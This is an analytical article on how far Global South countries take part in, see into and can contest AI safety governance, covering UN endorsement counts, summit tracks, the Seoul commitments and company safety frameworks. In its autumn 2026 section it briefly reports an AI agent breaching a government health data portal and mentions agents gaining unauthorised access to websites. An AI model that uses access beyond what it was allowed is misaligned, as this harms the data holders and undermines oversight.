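# Global South participation and transparency in AI safety governance

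## What participation, visibility and contestability mean

AI safety governance is the laws, treaties, summit declarations, technical standards and company policies that governments and companies use to try to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and people use them almost everywhere.

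International initiatives on AI governance have multiplied quickly. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) reports that Global Partners Digital had identified more than 50 by October 2023, nearly a quarter of them inside the UN system. Since then governments have added a series of AI summits, starting at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, a network of AI safety institutes (state-backed bodies that test advanced models and research their risks), the European Union's AI Act and two new UN bodies. Summit hosts and their critics disagree about how much poorer countries participate in these efforts. They are often arguing about different things, because "inclusion" can mean signing a text, attending a meeting, publishing a document online or getting a clause changed.

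### Who belongs to the Global South

Global South here means the countries of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of Asia and Oceania, that international bodies class as developing or that organise as developing countries, for instance in the Group of 77, a negotiating bloc at the UN. The label is more political than geographical, so it excludes Australia and New Zealand.

Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, defends the term "Global South" as an expression of solidarity but notes that it obscures differences between countries in political regime, level of development, ideology and geopolitical interest. It also obscures poor and subjugated groups inside rich countries, and rich elites inside poor ones. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority", by which they mean countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean,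 Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities others have racialised as minorities. In practice, the countries covered by the two terms overlap heavily, and the same cases are hard to classify under both.

China is the hardest country to classify. At the UN it negotiates alongside the developing countries, as "the Group of 77 and China". But its companies compete with American ones at the frontier of AI, and Okolo and Raji describe it as the exception to Western dominance in computing power, data and expertise. Png notes that observers have seen its Digital Silk Road, a programme of technology investment abroad, both as neocolonialism and as a workable alternative to dependence on the West. On most questions about who writes the rules for frontier AI, China belongs with the rule-makers.

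The Gulf states and Singapore raise the same problem on a smaller scale. All of them belong to the Group of 77. The United Arab Emirates has a state-sponsored family of models called Falcon, and the Emirati company G42 published a safety framework for frontier AI in February 2025, as Okolo (2025) describes in *A new writing series*. Okolo counts Southeast Asia in the Global Majority, yet she calls India's AI Safety Institute, launched in January 2025, the first in any Global Majority country. Singapore had designated its Digital Trust Centre as a safety institute in May 2024, so her claim holds only if Singapore is excluded. The definition matters because a count of Southern participants that relies heavily on Singapore, the Emirates or China is weak evidence about participation by Malawi or Bolivia.

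### Company frameworks and governance processes

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The company writes the framework, applies it and can amend it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, a China-based forum, therefore lists such documents under industry self-regulation, separately from agreements between states.

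A governance process is a summit, law-making procedure, standards body or UN forum in which participants make rules or commitments on AI. It has members, an agenda and a way of settling on a text, so an outsider can at least ask for a seat. Such processes can also influence companies' own safety frameworks. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of the Seoul summit of May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but each company decided the wording of its own.

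The home government, meaning the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters, is between the two. It can legislate for the company directly. A foreign government can set conditions for its own market, but how seriously the company takes them depends largely on how much it would lose by leaving.

### Three tests and where they come from

Participation is meaningful when it has a traceable influence on the agenda, the text or the decision, so attendance alone does not qualify. The idea comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), an article about federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods in American cities. It ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the end product. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials set out to "educate" or "cure" participants. Arnstein calls the next three rungs (informing,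 consultation and placation) tokenism, because citizens may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens negotiate or hold the majority of the seats only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

The ladder needs some adjustment before it fits relations between states. Arnstein's "have-nots" were residents dealing with a city hall. The government of a developing country can be a have-not at a summit and the powerholder at home, and its seat in Geneva does not automatically give a voice to its nurses or trade unions. Arnstein warned that neither side is a single bloc and that a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs. Traceable influence also requires less than her top rungs do, and a low rung such as consultation can sometimes achieve it. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local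 shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained in a consultation that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the programme switched to setting up credit institutions.

Critics call empty participation in AI "participation-washing". Png describes the same pattern as a "paradox of participation", in which an institution can include people in proportion to their numbers without shifting the power to set agendas, distribute resources and make decisions. On this view, inviting more countries is weak evidence that they have more influence. Attendance may still be a precondition for influence, since an absent government cannot propose an amendment.

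Visibility is the ability of an outsider to learn what a framework or process requires, what the developer or institute tested, who made the decisions and on what evidence. Outsiders may learn very little from publication alone. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) sets out ten limitations of transparency as a way of holding computer systems to account. It starts from the idea that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Readers can check little in a framework that names a dangerous capability but omits the test for it.

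Contestability is the ability of an affected party to challenge a rule, assessment or decision before someone who must answer and can change it. A help desk that replies but cannot change the model does not meet this definition, and neither does a board that can change the model but need not reply. The term owes most to the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. They had in mind a person facing a decision such as a refused loan. Extending the idea to a government that objects to a company's risk assessment goes beyond that case and has a much weaker legal basis.

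Some advocates treat contestability as part of transparency. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), an index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), recommends algorithmic transparency "including the ability to contest adverse outcomes". This is a sensible demand to make of governments, but as a description it blurs transparency and contestability, which often occur separately.

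### How the tests come apart

In one of Arnstein's cases, residents could see a plan but had no effective way to challenge it. Elected residents in Providence, Rhode Island, met to discuss where the city would place six playgrounds for small children. Black representatives pointed out that the plan gave four to the white district and two to theirs, although the neighbourhood was half black and half white. An official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs, which most of the residents did not understand, and they endorsed the plan. A foreign reader of a company's safety framework is in a similar position, because anyone can download the framework but doing so gives them no right to an answer.

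People who take part in a consultation may also be unable to find out what happened to their answers. Officials in the 1960s surveyed poor neighbourhoods so often that some residents began to demand a fee. "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions," one woman complained, except that the surveyor got paid. She had no record of the answers or of what officials did with them. Similarly, if the drafters of an AI code publish neither the submissions they receive nor their reasons for accepting or rejecting them, no one can trace whether an organisation's comments influenced the code.

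Being able to vote on a proposal does not give people the information they need to judge it. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked some 300 residents to vote by show of hands on each part of a funding proposal they had not helped to write. An observer compared asking them who favoured a health clinic to asking who favours motherhood. In surveys elsewhere, mothers ranked playgrounds high without knowing that free prepaid health insurance was possible. A government is in much the same position when it endorses a declaration on frontier AI risks but only the developer and its home government have seen the test results.

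### An invented example: the health ministry's chatbot

In a hypothetical case, the health ministry of a low-income country runs a chatbot that answers questions from pregnant women and community nurses. A local contractor built it on a foreign company's frontier model, which the ministry accesses over the internet and pays for by use. The chatbot answers well in English, but after some months nurses report that in one of the country's main languages it confuses two medicines and sometimes tells women with danger signs to wait until morning.

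Okolo writes that governments across Africa, Asia and Latin America increasingly buy AI systems developed mainly in Western contexts and rely on large technology companies for computing. She adds that widely used tests of model ability cover non-Western languages and social contexts poorly.

The ministry can read the company's safety framework and any test results the company has published. The framework probably deals with catastrophic misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and may contain nothing on medical advice in the language concerned. The ministry may be unable to learn whether anyone tested the model in that language, or whether last month's update caused the problem. It can see the wrong answers in its own logs, but not why the model gave them.

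The ministry can hold the contractor to the contract, but the contractor cannot alter the model. The company could alter it, and may well do so if asked, but the ministry would be relying on a favour rather than a formal procedure. The regulator in the company's home country, if there is one, may have no duty to hear a complaint from another country's ministry. The ministry could still switch the chatbot off. That would protect the women but deprive them of the service, and it would leave the model unchanged for every other customer who writes in that language.

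The ministry's country did not help write the company's framework. There is at least a count of participation in writing the rules that states have agreed among themselves.

### Seven states in everything, 118 in nothing

The count comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group that the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. The group checked which states were parties to seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies (2019); the G20's AI principles (2019); the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022); the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024); a statement by G7 ministers (2023); the Bletchley summit declaration (2023); and the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024).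 Seven states were parties to all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were parties to none, and the remaining 68 of the UN's 193 members were parties to some, most of them to only one or two.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
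| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

If the ministry's country lies in Africa, the odds are eight in nine that it was party to none of them.

The counting method explains part of the result. A state counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant intergovernmental text; membership of the European Union or the African Union alone was not enough. One of the seven texts was a G7 statement, so no state outside the G7 could have been party to all seven. The seven states that were party to all of them are therefore the G7 members, and a different sample of texts would have produced a different number. The figure of 118 states party to none depends less on the sample, because endorsing any one of the seven texts would have taken a state off that list.

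The count of 118 absent countries still covers only seven texts, although IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, a news report on the study, describes those countries as missing altogether. The advisory body left out regional and UN initiatives, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 states adopted. Had the sample included that recommendation, almost no country would have counted as absent. The count also does not measure influence. Arnstein complained that officials measured participation by how many people came to meetings, and a tally of endorsements has the same weakness. It can show which governments did not take part, but it cannot separate the states that drafted a text from those that only signed the finished version. The figures are also dated, as 92 countries and international organisations signed the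 New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026, according to Sengupta, and the UN General Assembly has created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### The index of 40 countries

A second source, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), with a preface by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, covers fewer countries in more detail. It scores 40 countries on their exposure to AI incidents and cyber risk, their safety institutions, laws and frameworks, research, international participation and planning for existential risk. The United States scores highest, with 76.0 out of 100, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). Singapore scores 65.1, Saudi Arabia 43.9, India 27.5, Brazil 26.0 and South Africa 24.9. Peru scores lowest, with 15.8.

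Zeng concludes that developed countries are generally better prepared. This fits the top of the table but not the lower ranks, where India and Brazil place above Spain, Sweden, Denmark and Belgium. Because 28 of the 40 countries score between 15 and 28 points, small scoring choices can move a country in that range many places. Argentina, for example, ranks thirteenth, and the compilers count its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security as a national safety institution.

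The table records which countries took part in ten international activities. Five of these were for governments: the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, two texts from summits on military AI, and the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes in 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore took part in all five. India and Indonesia each took part in two, and Brazil in one. South Africa's only mark in the table is for the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which individual scientists and executives signed. Argentina, Malaysia, Peru and Thailand have no marks. Denmark has none either, but it votes on EU law, so an empty row does not always mean that a country has no say.

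The World Internet Conference report repeats the figure of six as evidence of poor representation, but Zeng co-led that report too, and it doesn't measure representation again. The sample is also narrow in a way that matters for the health ministry. It includes no low-income countries, and South Africa is the only African country. Kenya, which belongs to the network of safety institutes, is missing.

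National AI frameworks in the Global South cover fewer topics than those in the Global North and are less often binding. The Global Index on Responsible AI tracks which topics these frameworks cover. Between its first and second editions, the average rose from 2.5 topics to 4.7 for Global South countries and from 8.2 to 11.1 for Global North countries, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. However, 78% of the framework cases in the South are non-binding, compared with 42% in the North. A ministry seeking to hold a foreign company to account may well find that its own country's AI framework contains advice but no duty it can enforce against the company.

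## The arguments for wide participation and for small groups

Advocates of wide participation argue that the absence of most developing countries from the main AI governance texts makes the rules less effective and less fair. They say that rules that bind only a few countries will fail as the technology spreads, that drafters overlook harms they have never encountered, and that people should have a say in the risks they bear. Supporters of small groups answer that only a few states can control the companies building the most advanced AI, and that a small group can agree sooner.

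### Effectiveness

In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, an essay from shortly before the Bletchley summit, Adan argues that AI capabilities that a few countries have today will probably reach many more, because development is getting cheaper, technical knowledge is spreading and key resources are appearing free online. For some risks, one country with weak rules can undo the efforts of all the others. Adan gives the example of biological design tools, which need relatively little computing power. If a single country fails to stop the publication of a tool that helps people build biological weapons, the consequences could be global. Adan concludes that exclusive arrangements will mostly fail unless they eventually expand.

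Older AI capabilities spread more readily than frontier ones. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites UN figures showing that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. Other countries may be able to copy today's best models in a few years, but the frontier will have moved by then. The effectiveness argument is therefore strongest for cheap, dangerous tools and weakest for risks that only the largest models pose.

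Where capabilities do spread, many countries must eventually apply the rules, but this doesn't show that they must help write them. Adan acknowledges two cases of late adoption. Countries around the world copied the EU's data protection law, and a plan for a minimum corporate tax began in the OECD and the G20 before expanding to more than 130 countries. To support including countries in the drafting, Adan adds that governments involved early stay more committed, and that early texts can lock in features that deter later joiners.

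Adan's evidence for this is two failed treaties, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which seemingly faltered because they shut countries out. This evidence is weak, since the investment talks collapsed in 1998 after France, an insider, withdrew, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting treaty in 2012. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is a better test. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, yet China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries' costs. The protocol survived their late arrival, but its founders had to reopen the terms to bring them in. To be effective, an agreement therefore needs to give countries an early say mainly where latecomers could not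 change the terms, or where the damage might come before they joined.

Adan also warned that excluded countries might join rival coalitions, and pointed to China's efforts to win over developing countries. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, had 24 signatories, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama. Exclusion from safety talks may have little to do with these groupings, even though they resemble what Adan predicted. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, experts said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models. A seat in a drafting group would not provide that. The experts also said that the Chinese organisation had few African participants, and described it as more of an optics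 exercise than a clear commitment.

### Knowledge

According to the knowledge argument, AI systems fail differently in different languages and settings, and developers and regulators far from those settings will miss some of the failures, so people who know the settings must take part. Png cites South Africa's Smart ID, which reminds some citizens of the population register with which the apartheid government segregated them. A privacy reviewer in California might well see only an ordinary identity card. Png also notes that Cambridge Analytica used its election analytics in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies. If companies first try products where safeguards are weak, evidence of harm may also appear there first.

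Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that generic global frameworks often miss weaknesses specific to the place where AI is deployed. They compare AI with nuclear power and cite the Bataan plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as a case of ignoring local risks. The comparison supports local safety assessment but does not establish who should take part in international negotiations.

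Much of the relevant knowledge belongs to people outside government. In the hypothetical example of the health ministry's chatbot, nurses noticed the errors, and a linguist or a medical researcher could have designed a test to find them earlier. Workers who label training data, many of them in the Global South, know things about AI systems that few diplomats do. Governments also have some relevant information, such as hospital records and their contracts for buying AI, and they can order agencies to report incidents. But on its own, the knowledge argument supports paying local testers and giving them a way to reach developers more than it supports inviting more ministers.

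The argument for wide participation becomes an argument for membership, rather than an advisory role, when the dispute is about which harms count, because advisers answer the questions that members ask. Png wants the agenda to include data workers' conditions, mineral extraction and the testing of unfinished products on vulnerable populations, and wants the people harmed to define the issues. Supporters of a narrow agenda reply that a forum covering all of this would make less progress on the most capable models. Both sides have a point, and more local data would not settle the dispute, because they disagree about what AI safety governance is for.

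### Legitimacy

Adan argues that it is unethical to exclude most countries from decisions about AI systems that can affect them. If a leading developer country releases a system that can spread misinformation, people may use it for that anywhere in the world. Wiaterek and colleagues add that risks are likely to fall hardest on states with few resources to absorb a shock. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost the economy about 2.4% of annual GDP. The attack shows how exposed a small state can be, though they don't attribute it to AI. They also put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion. That figure is unreliable because Africa's combined GDP is in the trillions, which makes $4.12 billion well under 1% of it.

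The principle that those who bear risks should have a say doesn't specify how much of a say. Taken literally, it would give almost everyone a vote on every frontier model. A more workable version gives people a stronger claim when they have more at stake and less ability to avoid the risk. A country that can refuse a product has less need of a vote on it than one whose power grid an AI-assisted attacker might hit even if it refused the product. In many cases, a right to information and a hearing may be enough.

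Governments also may not speak for the people at risk. Png describes how the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took legal action against the Kenyan government's digital identity system, arguing that it violated constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. At a summit, Kenya's delegation would have represented the government these groups were challenging.

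The consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue of July 2026 suggest that a forum made up only of governments would probably have set different priorities from one that included the other respondents. Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The respondents were self-selected, however, and the results don't separate Southern governments from Northern ones. A ministry without trained staff may also reasonably think that capacity has to come before safety.

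None of this justifies leaving the governments out. The Kenyan groups could sue because Kenya has a constitution and courts, but they have no comparable way to challenge a foreign developer's home government. If their own government is absent, probably no participant has a duty to consider them. The legitimacy argument supports including governments and also giving civil society its own way to take part.

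### The case for small groups

Adan gives three reasons why officials in rich countries prefer small forums. The first is that a small group of similar parties reaches consensus more easily. The second is that most of the risk currently comes from the few countries that host leading developers, so agreement among them could reduce much of it. The third is that other countries can adopt the results later. The computing figures support the second reason, at least for frontier AI. The governments of those few countries also have direct power over the companies, which 150 other countries would not gain by signing a declaration.

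Those with that power may not want to use it. Chesterman criticises writing on AI governance that asks what "we" should do, because the word hides differences between states and companies. States control markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. Each may have little incentive to act for a common end. A small group therefore contains the parties best able to reduce the risk and those with the most to lose commercially from doing so.

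Urgency strengthens the case for small groups. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. A treaty that needed 193 governments to agree would take years and might end with wording weak enough to suit all of them. If some capability is dangerous now, it makes little sense for the two or three governments that can restrict it to wait for such a treaty.

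The early AI summits are the usual evidence that small groups work, but they also show that a group can stay manageable without consisting only of rich countries. Britain invited 28 participants to the ministerial day at Bletchley, including Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, and all of them signed the declaration. A smaller set of participants agreed a further statement on safety testing the next day. The need for a small group does not by itself settle who should be in it.

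### Choosing participants by AI capability

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo by some 30 authors including Adan, proposes dividing the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its membership criteria could include a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over leading developers, its concentration of experts and its existing or planned regulation. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, and would include a broader set of countries invited by the host or Track 1's steering committee.

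The paper lists 16 potential members of Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. No African or Latin American country is on the list. Few people would place Spain or the Netherlands near the frontier of AI, so the list doesn't strictly follow frontier capability. Once regulation and expertise also count, Brazil, which has an AI bill, and Kenya, which belongs to the network of safety institutes, have arguable claims to membership. The paper concedes that fair criteria are hard to define and proposes that members review them periodically.

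The memo does recommend that the summits "actively incorporate" Global South perspectives, find ways for Global South countries to engage, and make sure that outcomes meet those countries' specific needs. It also recommends regular contact with the UN, rotating hosts among regions where feasible, and exploring collaboration between the safety institutes and countries outside their network.

The proposed structure makes some of this difficult. Only Track 1 members could bid to host or vote on bids, so with the 16 suggested members, hosting would never rotate to Africa or Latin America. Track 1 would also set its own agenda, and the authors want political declarations to concentrate on it. Leading AI companies could observe Track 1, while Nigeria's government would discuss the benefits of AI in Track 2. Countries in Track 2 might influence how others use AI for development but would have no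 formal part in deciding which risks are acceptable.

### Png's three roles

An invitation to Track 2 would fit Png's "paradox of participation", because it would include countries without giving them more power. Png sees inclusion as only a first step. She cites a scale that runs from ostracisation to exclusion, co-option, inclusion and finally integration, to which critical scholars would add structural reform. She borrows the word *gatopardismo* from the Bolivian thinker Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui to describe advocating revolutionary change while altering existing power only superficially.

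Png proposes three roles for Global South actors, by which she means governments, companies, universities and civil society:

- They would challenge arrangements that exclude them, for example through lawsuits, campaigns for moratoriums on facial recognition and resistance to lopsided proposals.
- They would act as experts on harm, with authority to interpret risks locally and to frame the issues.
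- They would develop alternative kinds of governance. These include sharing decisions with affected communities inside institutions, cooperation among Southern countries outside them, and a "political economy of resistance" beyond them.

The roles include forms of participation other than a government holding a seat. Acting as a challenger is probably the most practical, because a campaign or a lawsuit does not need the consent of the institution it targets. Sharing decisions requires consent that states with frontier developers have little obvious reason to give. Southern governments would have more bargaining power if they could withhold something those states wanted, such as access to a large market or scarce minerals, but few have enough of either to bargain alone.

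### The autumn of 2026

Two agreements show how much major governments and AI companies can decide without most of the Global South. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Apart from China, no country of the Global South took part in either.

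The accord has moved faster. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Such deadlines are easier to agree on when one government deals with six companies and the commitments are not binding. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

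The US–China talks have produced less. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to the Romanian news report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The clearest result came from Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent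 says*. Public accounts of the meeting do not make clear whether the formal session due in November took place.

The slow progress between the US and China suggests that rivalry can obstruct agreement as much as numbers do, since only two countries were involved. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Adding Brazil or Kenya would not have removed their rivalry. Because the US government rejects global governance of AI, the realistic alternative to these agreements was probably no agreement rather than a wider one.

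Whether the United States and China can manage a risk alone depends on the risk. They need little help from countries such as Malawi to stop an American or Chinese laboratory from losing control of an experimental agent. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent's possible topics also included the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Such groups can operate from almost any country, so other governments would have to help detect and stop them. The effectiveness argument for wide participation applies fully to this risk.

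Incidents can also affect countries that belong to neither agreement. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the United States or China was a likely trigger for an alert. An alert between Washington and Beijing would not help a third country unless one of the two governments passed it on.

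Urgency can justify starting with the few parties able to act, but is a poor reason for keeping everyone else uninformed. The two governments could forward warnings to affected countries without giving them a vote, and the six companies could publish their auditors' findings without reopening the accord. Neither step would have delayed the agreements. The milestones the White House announced in December include a date for hiring the auditors but not for publishing their findings.

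## The company safety frameworks promised at Seoul

Leading AI companies had made voluntary safety promises to governments more than two years before the White House accord. On 21 May 2024, during the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework promised to do so before the next summit, in France in February 2025. More companies had joined by the time of that summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The frameworks are now the main public source on how developers intend to handle severe risks.

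### What the companies promised outsiders

The text has eight numbered clauses, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Most concern a company's internal work, which is to assess risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, plan safeguards, and refrain from developing or deploying a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. Four clauses involve outsiders, and they favor a company's home government over other governments.

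| Clause | Home government | Any other government |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assessing risk | The company should consider its test results, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned, though a home government can nominate other bodies as testers |
| II. Setting thresholds | Gives input "as appropriate", and the thresholds should align with agreements it has joined | Gives input only if the company counts it as a "trusted actor" |
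| VII. Transparency | Should receive details withheld from the public, "as appropriate" | Reads what is public, and gets more only as a "trusted actor" |
| VIII. Outside involvement | Reads the company's explanation | Reads the same explanation |

The 16 original signatories had only six home governments: those of the United States (nine companies), South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (two each), and Canada, China and France (one each). No government in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia was among them. Britain's was not either, although it had announced the commitments. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company has its headquarters in California.

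A government outside the six can still receive information or give input, because "trusted actors" is an open category. But the company decides whom to trust, and the text sets no criteria for that decision. Even a home government has no guaranteed role, since the UK government repeated the qualifier in its press release on the commitments, saying that companies would take input on thresholds from trusted actors "including home governments as appropriate".

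Under Clause II, companies' thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements "to which their home governments are party". If most countries agreed on a limit but the United States did not join, the nine American signatories would not have promised to respect it. A developing country that wants to influence a company's thresholds through a treaty must therefore get that company's home government to join too.

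In clause VII the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, with two exceptions. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* quotes the same wording and calls the transparency commitment limited for this reason.

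The first exception is easy to defend, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack might also help an attacker. The second is harder to defend, because the company weighs its own commercial interest against the benefit to society, and nobody reviews its decision. For a foreign government, the obvious solution to both problems would be to receive the information in confidence. The clause provides for such sharing, but the only recipients it names are the company's home government and a body that government appoints.

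Clause VIII is the only one that mentions civil society, academics and the public. Companies promise to explain "how, if at all," these groups are involved in assessing risks, judging whether the framework is adequate and checking that the company follows it. Because of the words "if at all", a company could keep this promise by stating that it involves no one. Such a statement would still be useful for comparing companies, but the clause gives outsiders no right to take part.

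The text contains no procedure for objecting to a threshold and doesn't require companies to reply to objections. It also doesn't require a company to tell a government when a model has caused harm in that government's country. Two promises in the preamble could help outsiders more than the numbered clauses do. Companies say they will publicly report their models' limitations and unsuitable uses, and encourage third parties to find and report problems.

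### What a framework contains

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They published the study in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. The figures here come from the revision.

The group divides a framework into four parts. A company identifies risks, usually in two to four areas such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, or loss of human control over a model. It decides how much risk is acceptable and sets measurable thresholds. It describes its safeguards. Finally, it says who makes decisions and who checks them.

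Thresholds typically work as "if-then" rules that require a certain level of protection once a model reaches a certain level of capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, puts a model in the second of three tiers for biological and chemical risk if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it to an acceptable level.

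Twelve companies had published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. Six others had promised frameworks but not published them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung, which also signed at Seoul, appear on neither list. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers whose models have many users abroad, had neither signed at Seoul nor published a framework.

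None of the 12 frameworks came from a company based in China, which matters for countries in the Global South that choose Chinese models because they are cheap or free to download. The United Arab Emirates was the only member of the Group of 77 that was home to a company with one of the frameworks.

### How the frameworks scored

The researchers scored each framework against 65 criteria they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the four parts counted for a quarter of the total. A company received 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention it, 50% for moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. One researcher initially scored the first three parts, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

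| Company | Headquarters | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 34% |
| OpenAI | United States | 33% |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 24% |
| Meta | United States | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (parent in United States) | 20% |
| Microsoft | United States | 18% |
| Amazon | United States | 18% |
| xAI | United States | 16% |
| NVIDIA | United States | 16% |
| Magic | United States | 11% |
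| Naver | South Korea | 10% |
| Cohere | Canada | 8% |

The median was 18%. The scores are low, but they measure a young industry against practices that others developed over decades, and Stelling and colleagues describe the benchmark as aspirational. A better comparison is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. That is three times the median, so a typical company could improve its framework a great deal by borrowing from its peers, but no one has shown that a single company could carry out all of these practices together.

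Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. G42 ranked third, but the study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The researchers also suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

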